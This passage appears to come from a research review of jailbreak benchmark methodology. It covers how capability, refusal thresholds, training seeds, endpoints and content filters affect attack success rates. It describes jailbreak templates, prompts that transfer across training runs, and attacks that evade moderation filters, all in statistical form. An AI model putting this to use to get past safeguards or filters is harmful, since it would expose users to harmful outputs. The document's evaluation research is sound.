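Capability benchmarks are a standard of comparison because several studies have found strong common factors in their scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three correlated factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a dominant first component in the scores of 77 base models, which have not been trained to chat or follow instructions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* has the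 largest sample, with 4,395 open models and 19 parts of a benchmark of difficult tasks.

| Analysis | Models | Average correlation between tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | – | nearly 80% |
| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% |

The last column mixes different quantities. The 33% is low partly because Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads the shared variance over three factors, which together explain 82%. If all 27 of their tasks correlated at 0.56, a first principal component would explain about 58%. Their three-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70, as they expected from such a small panel. The 72% is a share of the variance that five factors together explain, not of the total variance.

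Ilić and Gignac note that people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance. By that standard, the average correlation of 0.49 between Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks isn't low. Unlike the human figures, however, that average depends heavily on a few cases, and it fell to 0.12 without the three most resistant models.

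Shared methods could inflate the capability factor too. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used come from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. But one of the other three, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems that requires open-ended answers. It correlates with the 11 multiple-choice tests at 0.58 to 0.80, averaging 0.68. So the general factor holds across formats, and jailbreak tests mostly lack this kind of evidence.

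### Scale as a common cause

A strong factor doesn't have to reflect a single ability inside the model. Training a model with more computing power usually improves its reading, arithmetic and general knowledge, so the scores rise together even if the model handles each task differently.

Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models from many families, the general factor had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of parameters.

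Model size explains only part of the variation that the tests share, though. When *Quantifying construct validity* removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19. Much of the shared variation remained, perhaps because parameter counts ignore the quantity and quality of the training data.

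The thesis goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In its preferred statistical model, which includes size and puts the scores on a logistic scale, the 72% factor splits into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the same model without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the factor, not the inclusion of size. A variance share can therefore depend heavily on the scale used for the scores.

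For jailbreak tests, a developer's spending on safety could play the same part as compute.

### Capability and jailbreak scores in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They first standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. Each model's capability score is the weighted sum

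$$C_m = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{mj}$$

where z is the model's standardised score on benchmark j and w is that benchmark's weight in the component. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. They repeated the procedure on 27 base models. The last three rows below are jailbreak tests, and the row above them uses the same kind of harmful requests without an attack.

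| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Deliberately tricky inference questions (ANLI) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | -0.66 | -0.67 |
| Plain harmful requests | -0.66 | -0.18 |
| Human-written templates | -0.79 | -0.31 |
| Prompts refined by a second model | -0.79 | -0.43 |
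| Automatically optimised suffixes | -0.62 | -0.28 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average in chat models. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and ANLI are therefore hard to distinguish from capability tests, while the jailbreak tests clearly measure something else. Ren and colleagues class ANLI under adversarial robustness along with the jailbreak tests, but that label can mislead. ANLI contains questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and more capable models answer more of them correctly.

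Among chat models, capability correlates negatively with scores on all three jailbreak tests, so the more capable models tended to do slightly worse. The strongest correlation is -0.43, with a 95% interval from about -0.70 to -0.05 across 26 models, and the intervals for the other two include zero. Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. All three tests used fixed prompts, so the result is less informative about adaptive attacks.

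Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' truthfulness factor may partly reflect capability, given the high correlation for TruthfulQA. That may also help explain why the factor was almost unrelated to refusal. This is only a possibility, because the two studies scored the benchmark differently.

### Why a capable model can have a higher ASR

The base models show most clearly how capability can raise an ASR. They have had little or no refusal training, so differences in resistance can't explain much of the variation between them. Yet the more capable ones had much higher ASRs under the same templates, with a correlation of -0.79 between capability and safety. The most likely reason is that the less capable models more often produced incoherent or irrelevant text, as Huang and colleagues saw in smaller models, and the grader counts such text as a failed attack.

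The same thing can happen with chat models. An ASR is roughly the product of two rates:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{answer counts as harmful} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose a small model complies with 60% of requests, but only 30% of its compliant answers are good enough to count as successful attacks. Its ASR is 18%. A larger model complies with only 30% of requests, but 90% of its compliant answers count, so it has a higher ASR, 27%, even though it refuses more often.

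Refusal training seems to have weakened the link with capability, since the correlation for templates is only -0.31 in chat models. But capability may still affect these models' scores in both directions. More capable models may recognise more disguised requests but also give more useful answers when they comply. These effects could cancel, leaving a correlation near zero even if capability affects every score.

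Ren and colleagues describe a clearer case of one score mixing two quantities. The Brier score measures the squared error of a model's probability estimates, and it is the sum of two terms. The first is calibration error, which is small if, for example, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The second shrinks as the model answers more questions correctly. Across chat models on MMLU, the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) has a 0.955 correlation with accuracy, while calibration error, also reversed, has a correlation of only 0.20. Comparing models by Brier score therefore mostly compares their accuracy. An ASR mixes compliance and usefulness in much the same way, and reporting the two rates separately would avoid the problem.

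### Newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* repeated the comparison with newer models and a different jailbreak test, which used the three published templates described earlier. Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was only +0.08.

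That weak result doesn't seem to be due to a useless measure of capability. On nearly the same models, the capability composite correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks that required long conversations and tools. But the composite measures only knowledge and reasoning on exam questions.

With 41 models, including several from 2026, the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety rose to +0.34, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60. Capability would account for about 12% of the variation in jailbreak ranks, or 36% at the top of the interval. The interval for the change in correlation runs from -0.14 to +0.69, so the data don't show that safety and capability have become more closely linked.

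The correlation also varies between developers. Among each developer's own models, it was +0.67 for Anthropic, +0.64 for OpenAI and +0.80 for Qwen, but -0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral. The negative values mean very little because each comes from only four models, and three quarters of the possible orderings of four models give a correlation at least that far from zero.

Among the more capable models, jailbreak scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, where 1 is safest. The true range may be wider, since Wang and colleagues elsewhere give DeepSeek-V3 a score of 0.37 and class it as highly capable. Either way, knowing that a model is capable leaves its jailbreak score very uncertain.

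The sign of the correlation differs between the 2024 study and this one, probably partly because they tested different models. Ren and colleagues tested only open models, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters and may have been too weak to write convincing harmful answers. Wang and colleagues included commercial models from companies that invest heavily in both capability and safety. The relation between capability and jailbreak scores seems to depend on the set of models tested.

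These weak correlations rule out the simplest rival explanation, that jailbreak tests just measure capability. Jailbreak safety also correlated far more strongly with AgentHarm (+0.72) than with capability (+0.08), which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske require, though the +0.72 is uncertain.

But a weak correlation with capability doesn't show what a jailbreak test measures, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with capability. And the wide variation among capable models, much of which is between companies, could come from companies training their models to refuse more or less readily.

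### The threshold for refusing

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or spot tumours on scans, separates caution from accuracy. Suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it appears and refuses any request that scores above some threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

Two changes would make such a model refuse more harmful requests. Training could separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly, so the model answers fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. Or it could lower the threshold for refusal, so the model refuses more of both. These changes can't be distinguished using a benchmark that contains only harmful requests.

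Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. If the numbers in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the groups and the position of the threshold are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.645. A larger d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

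In this invented example, model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.645 - (-0.253), or 1.90.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 95% | 90% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 40% | 5% |
| ASR | 5% | 10% |
| d′ (separation) | 1.90 | 2.93 |
| c (threshold) | -0.70 | 0.18 |

A has half B's ASR only because it refuses eight times as many harmless requests. It is much worse than B at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If B's developer lowered its refusal threshold until B also refused 95% of harmful requests, B would refuse only about 10% of harmless ones. If B refused 40% of harmless requests, as A does, its ASR would fall to about 0.4%.

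The difference in separation would also be easier to establish than the difference in ASR. With 100 requests of each kind, the gap of 1.03 in d′ has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.72, so it probably isn't due to chance. The 5-point gap in ASR has a margin of about ±7 points, so it could be due to chance.

Readiness to refuse can also make different jailbreak tests agree. Suppose an attack disguises harmful requests so that they appear one unit less harmful to both models. A's ASR rises from 5% to 26%, and B's from 10% to 39%. A second attack that worked in a completely different way but lowered apparent harm by the same amount would give the same result. Both tests would rank A first because it has a lower threshold for refusing, even though it is no better than B at recognising disguises. Agreement between jailbreak tests is therefore weak evidence for resistance unless somebody also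 checks how the models treat harmless requests.

Luo and colleagues' results fit this picture for Llama 3.1 8B, where successful templates weakened the internal signs of harm, but not for Mistral.

d′ is also hard to calculate when a model refuses every harmful request on a test, because H is then 100% and z(H) is infinite. Analysts usually add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total, but the result then depends on the number of requests. A perfect record gives a z(H) of about 2.58 on 100 requests and 2.94 on 300. Many recent models refuse nearly every plain harmful request, so d′ is informative only if the test includes harder ones. The value also depends on the harmless requests, because a recipe is much easier to distinguish from bomb-making instructions than a chemistry question is.

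### A test that rewards answering "unsafe" every time

R-Judge's official safety score gives too little weight to harmless cases. The benchmark contains records of both safe and unsafe actions by agents, though it isn't a jailbreak test. Its score is F1, which balances precision and recall.

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its score is

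$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 models they tested. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Real models can benefit in the same way as this program. The table gives results for three. The shares of unsafe records flagged and the F1 values for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were calculated from the rounded rates that Wang and colleagues published. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records a model labels correctly and the share of safe records it labels correctly.

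| | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 96% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 84% | 14% | about 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama and o3-mini have almost the same F1 score but behave in nearly opposite ways. Llama flags almost everything as unsafe, while o3-mini misses nearly half of the unsafe records but rarely raises a false alarm. Balanced accuracy clearly distinguishes the two, and a program that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.50 on it, the same as random guessing.

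On R-Judge, the constant answer at least loses some precision. On a test with only harmful requests, such as AdvBench, it would lose nothing.

R-Judge also suggests that capability and caution affect different parts of a safety score. MMLU correlates at +0.71 with balanced accuracy and +0.76 with F1, but at only +0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labels correctly. Telling safe records from unsafe ones seems to require general ability, while a model's readiness to label a record unsafe seems to depend much less on it. If jailbreak tests work in a similar way, their weak correlation with capability could partly reflect differences in how readily models refuse. A measure of how well models separate disguised harmful requests from disguised harmless ones might correlate more strongly with capability than ASR does.

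### How much of refusal is caution?

The best evidence on this comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They found a correlation of 0.67 to 0.77 between refusals of harmful requests (in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) and refusals of harmless ones (in OR-Bench-Hard).

Signal detection theory gives a rough way to interpret those figures. If models differed only in their thresholds, the two refusal rates would rise and fall together and correlate at +1 on the z scale. If they differed only in how well they separated the two kinds of request, better models would refuse more harmful and fewer harmless requests, for a correlation of -1. When both vary, and independently of each other, the correlation is

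$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)-\mathrm{Var}(d'/2)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(d'/2)}$$

Correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 then imply that the threshold's variance is roughly five to eight times the separation's, on the same scale. Most of the difference in how often these models refuse plain harmful requests would then come from caution rather than accuracy. The ratio is only approximate, because the calculation treats the published IRT standings as z scores and ignores noise and grading errors.

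HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89, which is higher than either correlates with refusals of harmless requests, so they narrowly pass the discriminant test. Both benchmarks also use mostly plain requests, and a model's threshold for refusing could matter less under attacks that don't work by making a request look harmless.

Wang and colleagues found less evidence that blanket refusal explains good scores on AgentHarm. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, plus some harmful prompts for contrast. After adjusting for capability, they found a correlation of -0.01 between safety on AgentHarm and over-refusal across 17 models. If blanket refusal explained the good scores, that correlation should have been clearly positive.

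The check is weak, however. With 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.5 to +0.5. Also, only two models refused more than 15% of harmless prompts, Claude 3 Haiku (60%) and o3-mini (30%). Those two ranked second and fourth of 18 for safety on AgentHarm, which is compatible with caution having some effect. The comparison also uses AgentHarm's plain malicious tasks, not the jailbreak templates.

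Measuring over-refusal on ordinary requests can also miss caution triggered by jailbreak templates. A model may answer harmless questions normally but refuse almost anything inside a familiar template. Suppose it refuses 98% of harmful requests in the template and 97% of harmless ones. Its ASR is 2%, but its d′ for requests in that template is only 0.17, so it is responding to the template and hardly at all to whether the request is harmful. This is a useful defence that affects few honest users, since they would rarely put something like a recipe request in a known jailbreak template. But it gives no reason to expect the model to resist an unfamiliar template.

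## Does the score belong to the model or to one training run and service?

A name like Llama 3.1 8B refers to the result of one training run. A second run of the same recipe would have produced different weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns. The name of a commercial model refers to an online service, whose provider can change the weights, settings or filters without changing the name. A jailbreak score might therefore belong to one run, or to one version of a service, rather than to the model a developer designed. The comparisons so far have not allowed for this, because they treated each model's name as the name of one fixed object.

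### Training the same model again

Developers seldom train a large model twice because each run is so expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* therefore uses DataDecide, a public collection of small models covering 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a body of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. For each one, DataDecide includes three models of 1 billion parameters from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The three runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

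The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests. They ran this training twice from each base model, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

Each model therefore has a profile of 3,212 failure rates. The correlation between two profiles shows whether the same prompts break both models, and it ignores how often each model breaks overall. After correction for noise, the average correlations were:

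| What two models share | Correlation between profiles |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

In all 25 recipes, pairs from a single pretraining run correlated more strongly (at least 0.966) than pairs from separate runs on the same data (at most 0.857).

These averages give a rough breakdown of what determines whether a prompt breaks a model. If all the profiles vary by about the same amount, the correlation between two models is the share of the variation they have in common. On that assumption, about 78% of the variation is common to all 150 models. The data recipe accounts for another 3%, the pretraining run for 17%, and the order of the post-training examples for 2%.

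The 78% comes mostly from differences in difficulty. All the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to comply with the strongest templates. In the earlier equation for a score, this is the shared shift, which cancels when we compare two models. Nearly four fifths of the 22% that distinguishes the models comes from the pretraining run.

Reusing the seed doesn't reproduce the profile. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. Models from runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds. Tiny differences in how the processors carried out the arithmetic apparently made the runs diverge.

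### Template, request and combination

Some of the prompts allow a closer look at what is particular to a run. In 1,212 of them, one of 300 harmful requests sits inside one of 91 templates, and the same templates and requests recur in many combinations. For each model, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

$$V_{tr} = \mu + T_t + R_r + \varepsilon_{tr}$$

V is the failure rate for template t with request r, and μ is the model's average failure rate. T is the effect of the template, R is the effect of the request, and ε is the remainder. Suppose a model fails 50% of the time on average, a template adds 20 points, and a request subtracts 10. The expected failure rate for the two together is 60%. If the measured rate is 85%, the remaining 25 points are ε, the part specific to that combination.

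| What two models share | Full failure rates | Remainders only |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Data recipe only | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.741 | 0.365 |

Removing the template and request effects raises the gap between the top two rows from 0.210 to 0.525. Those effects are similar in most of the models, so they had raised the correlation between separate runs. Results from models in the same run still agree almost completely without them. The weaknesses specific to a run therefore include more than a general weakness against one template or a general willingness to discuss one topic.

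A ranking of attacks tested on one model may not hold for a model from another training run, even one on the same data. The same template, out of 91, was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the lead reversed in 25% of comparisons between separate runs on the same data, compared with 2% within a run.

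Jailbreaks still carried over between runs. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model were 93% as effective on a model from another run of the same recipe. An attacker who found them on one model would lose little effectiveness by using them on the other, but might be wrong about which prompt was best.

### A stable average with an unstable profile

An ASR is an average over prompts, so two models can have the same ASR while failing on different prompts. The study attributes 49% of the variance in average failure rate between models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the post-training examples.

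The data seems to matter much more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. But the results don't settle whether the recipe or the run matters more. With only 25 recipes, the 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run, and a second grader gave a different split, 23% for the recipe and 49% for the run.

A single model's average failure rate typically differed from the long-run average for its recipe by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. Someone who compared two recipes by testing one model from each would have ranked them differently from the averages of all six models per recipe 23% of the time.

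If the variation between training runs follows a normal curve, two models trained separately from one recipe would differ by less than about 10 points 95% of the time. A new model that beats its predecessor by 3 points on such a test may have done so by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 37-point gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna under the StrongREJECT rubric, although nobody has measured the variation between training runs for those models.

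### Changing the safety examples

Changing the safety examples had a much larger effect than changing the pretraining data. For the three base models of one recipe, the researchers replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public sources. The average failure rate, as measured by the grader, fell from 49% to 25%, whereas the standard deviation between data recipes was 3.5 points.

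The replacement also changed which prompts broke the models. The profiles of two models with the same pretraining run but different safety examples correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate runs with the same safety examples. The pretraining run therefore dominates only when the safety training is fixed. Models that differed in both correlated at 0.470, so part of the 0.779 in the main study comes from its 150 models having learned refusal from the same examples, rather than from how hard the prompts are for language models in general to resist.

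Most of the drop occurred on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of machine-written jailbreaks. The correlation for the same run under different safety examples was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. The original safety examples included training data from WildJailbreak, so the models had been trained on material similar to the WildJailbreak test prompts.

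### Small models and a lenient grader

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, and all of them come from one training pipeline. The gap in correlation between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict the gap in a model hundreds of times larger.

The main grader, WildGuard, also misses many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which a human audit lowered to 27.8%. If WildGuard repeated a mistake on nearly identical responses, two models from one run would look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. The gap was 0.156 with their labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with WildGuard's labels on the same responses. The gap seems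 to be real but may be smaller than in the main figures.

All the prompts were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker would look for each model's weaknesses, so scores from adaptive attacks might vary less between training runs, even if each run had different weaknesses.

### When the service changes

Researchers usually reach large models through an endpoint, an online address that takes prompts and returns responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same test items to endpoints more than once and measured how often the verdicts changed. The median across endpoints was 2.8% of items for harmful requests graded by a classifier and 25% for truthfulness questions graded by text similarity. The similarity scorer converts a continuous score into a pass or a fail, so a small change in wording can flip the verdict.

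Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average, and even if all 2.8% went the same way, the score would move by less than 3 points. Ordinary variation in an endpoint therefore explains little of the disagreement between jailbreak tests, at least when the grader is stable.

Larger changes can happen over time. When one endpoint was retested after two months, its results changed on 33.6% of truthfulness items, though the researchers expected only 2.0% to change by chance. That 2.0% is far below the 25% median for the same scorer, so ordinary variation seems to depend heavily on the endpoint and the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the endpoint's behaviour had changed under the same name. A jailbreak score from before the change might therefore no longer apply, although this result doesn't show that the model's resistance to jailbreaks changed.

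They also found the opposite problem: two names in a catalogue apparently led to the same weights. The two entries disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than each disagreed with itself. A correlation study that included such a pair would count one model twice.

A provider can also change a model's score with a system prompt, without changing the weights. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, this raised a model's estimated standing by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the assumed standard deviation between models is 1.

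### Size, hosting and location

It can be hard to separate a model from the way it is run. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests each, first plain and then inside published jailbreak templates. With the templates, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. Three Llama models showed a similar decline.

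Size may not be the reason, because Pal ran the small models locally, compressed to 4 bits per weight, but reached the large ones through hosted services. The services also used different generation settings and may have had their own filters. Pal notes that the decisive control would be to run the same test on one model both ways.

Another part of the study comes close to that control. Pal sent template prompts to a hosted copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and attacks succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. The mix of prompts was different, but the result is close to the 51.2% for the local copy and far from the 12.6% for the largest Qwen model, so hosting alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

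The templates affected all twelve models by similar amounts on a suitable scale. In percentage points, the increase ranged from 7.6 to 59.0. But a percentage can't rise far when it is already high, so Pal compared log-odds:

$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Here p₁ is the ASR on plain requests and p₂ is the ASR with the templates. For the largest Qwen model, the rise from 1.8% to 12.6% is a shift of 2.06, so the odds of success rose about eightfold. The shifts for all twelve models were between 1.7 and 2.9, so much of the templates' effect was common to all of them. This shared effect again helps an attacker without changing which model looks safest.

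Pal also tested whether the user's apparent location matters, by routing requests through Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin. For the three models tested from all five cities, the standard deviation in ASR between cities was at most 2.5 percentage points, about what chance would produce. But the test could reliably detect a difference in one city only if it was at least 5 to 8 points. All three models were also behind a gateway, which may have hidden the user's city from the company running the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested without a gateway, and its ASR ranged from 8.8% to 10.1% in the three cities with usable results. The study found no sign of a location effect but can't rule out a modest one.

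### Filters around the model

Filters can change a score far more than a new training run or an ordinary change in a service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an Anthropic system in which separate classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs. The system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of the classifiers' training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

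*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar effect for a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%. But five of the six other safeguards in the study, including a system prompt that encouraged refusal, left the success rate within the margin of error of 74%.

When defences are weak, the score depends more on the underlying model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested six defences that act on a model's input on six models with published weights. Within any one attack route, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence, but this didn't hold across routes.

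A strong filter can make the underlying model almost irrelevant to how well a system resists jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of Anthropic's classifiers, one guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other Claude Opus 4. They argue that the difference in models hardly matters, because earlier work found that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

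Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, less than half the rate. If the two systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the newer classifiers are better. The systems also used different models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the classifiers.

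A filter can also change which attack looks strongest. The success rate against the whole system is

$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filters miss it} \mid \text{model fails})$$

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured how often attacks worked on models and how often they escaped filters. On Llama 3.1 8B without filters, an adaptive attack and an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks each succeeded 38% of the time. When OpenAI's moderation service checked both prompts and responses, 14% of the adaptive attempts escaped detection, compared with 76% of the programming ones.

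These figures limit how often each attack can have succeeded against the combined system. The adaptive attack can have succeeded at most 14% of the time, because only 14% of its attempts escaped the filter. For the programming attack, 38% of attempts worked on the model and 76% escaped the filter, so between 14% and 38% must have done both. Two attacks that look equally strong against the model alone can therefore differ greatly against a product that includes a filter.

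The same calculation applies to models. Suppose model X gives harmful answers to 60% of attacks and model Y to 20%, but the filters miss only 5% of X's harmful answers and 30% of Y's, perhaps because Y words them less openly. The complete systems then fail 3% and 6% of the time, so the model with the weaker refusal training ends up in the safer product. (These figures are invented.)

### The weights or the product?

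A score can describe the weights or the product, depending on how the tester accessed the model. The study of 150 small models tested weights, as did OpenAI when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol with production safeguards off. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead rates products. A test through an endpoint measures whatever the provider is running, and the tester may not know whether that includes a filter.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is designed to test either a bare model or a larger system with several models and controls, using only the prompt interface. This suits a buyer, who will use the whole system, but it is less useful for deciding whether resistance is a property of models, because a ranking could mix bare models with systems that have filters.

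Filters could also make different jailbreak tests agree, much as a mix of guarded and unguarded models can produce a strong first factor. Products with a filter will score as safer on every attack the filter catches, even if their underlying models have nothing in common. That agreement would no longer apply to a model if a company released it without its filter.

However, the filters aren't always separate from the weights. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues includes simple classifiers, called probes, that read the guarded model's internal activity while it writes. What a probe can detect depends partly on how the model represents harmful content, so the same design might work better with some models than others. The MLCommons benchmark's developers expect filtered systems to do better when the model inside is more resistant. Version 1.0 covers only eight models with published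 weights, so it doesn't test that prediction.

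## How can a test separate the model from the method?

Most jailbreak tests use a single grader, and many use a single attack. Their scores alone can't show how much the results would change with another grader or attack. Researchers can estimate this with generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, by varying the parts of the procedure. They can then use the estimates to plan a better test.

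A pupil's essay mark depends on the task and the rater as well as on the pupil. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats tasks and raters as samples from larger populations, in order to draw conclusions that would hold for other tasks and raters too. In a jailbreak test, models take the place of pupils, and the attacks, requests and graders are conditions that the tester could have chosen differently.

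### Estimating the variances

Suppose three models face the same two attacks, with everything else held fixed. The scores are invented ASRs.

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Y | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Z | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Attack 2 succeeds 10 points more often on average. If the attacks affected all models alike, each model would score 5 points below its own average under attack 1 and 5 points above it under attack 2. Y does exactly this, but all four scores for X and Z are 5 points off. The squares of those departures add up to 100, and dividing by the two degrees of freedom gives a model×attack variance of 50. (With one score per cell, this figure also includes noise.)

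The three averages have a variance of 225. Each covers only two attacks, so the interaction contributes 50/2, or 25, of that. The remaining 200 is the variance between the models. A full generalizability study also separates out the variance due to graders and requests. A decision study then uses these results to predict how well a test of a different size would work.

### More requests or more methods?

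Suppose such a study finds a variance of 100 for models, 60 for model×attack, 40 for model×grader and 200 for model×request, again in squared percentage points. If each attack, grader and request counts equally, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MG}}{n_g}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MR}}{n_r}}$$

where n is the number of attacks, graders or requests in the test. G is the correlation we should expect between this test and another of the same size with new attacks, graders and requests. The last column below gives the chance that the test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming normal distributions.

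| Attacks | Graders | Requests | Responses per model | G | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 300 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 500 | 0.83 | 87% |

Using twenty times as many requests hardly helps, because the model×request variance was already only 4 with 50 requests. The other 100 points of error come from using one attack and one grader, and adding requests can't reduce them. A test with six attacks and two graders does much better with less than a third of the responses. Adding attacks alone isn't enough, because a test with one grader can never exceed 0.71.

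*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found the same pattern in real data on the general quality of models' answers. On three of four benchmarks, two language-model graders with 30 items gave more reliable results than one grader could with any number of items. On the fourth, one grader needed 153 items to match two graders with 30.

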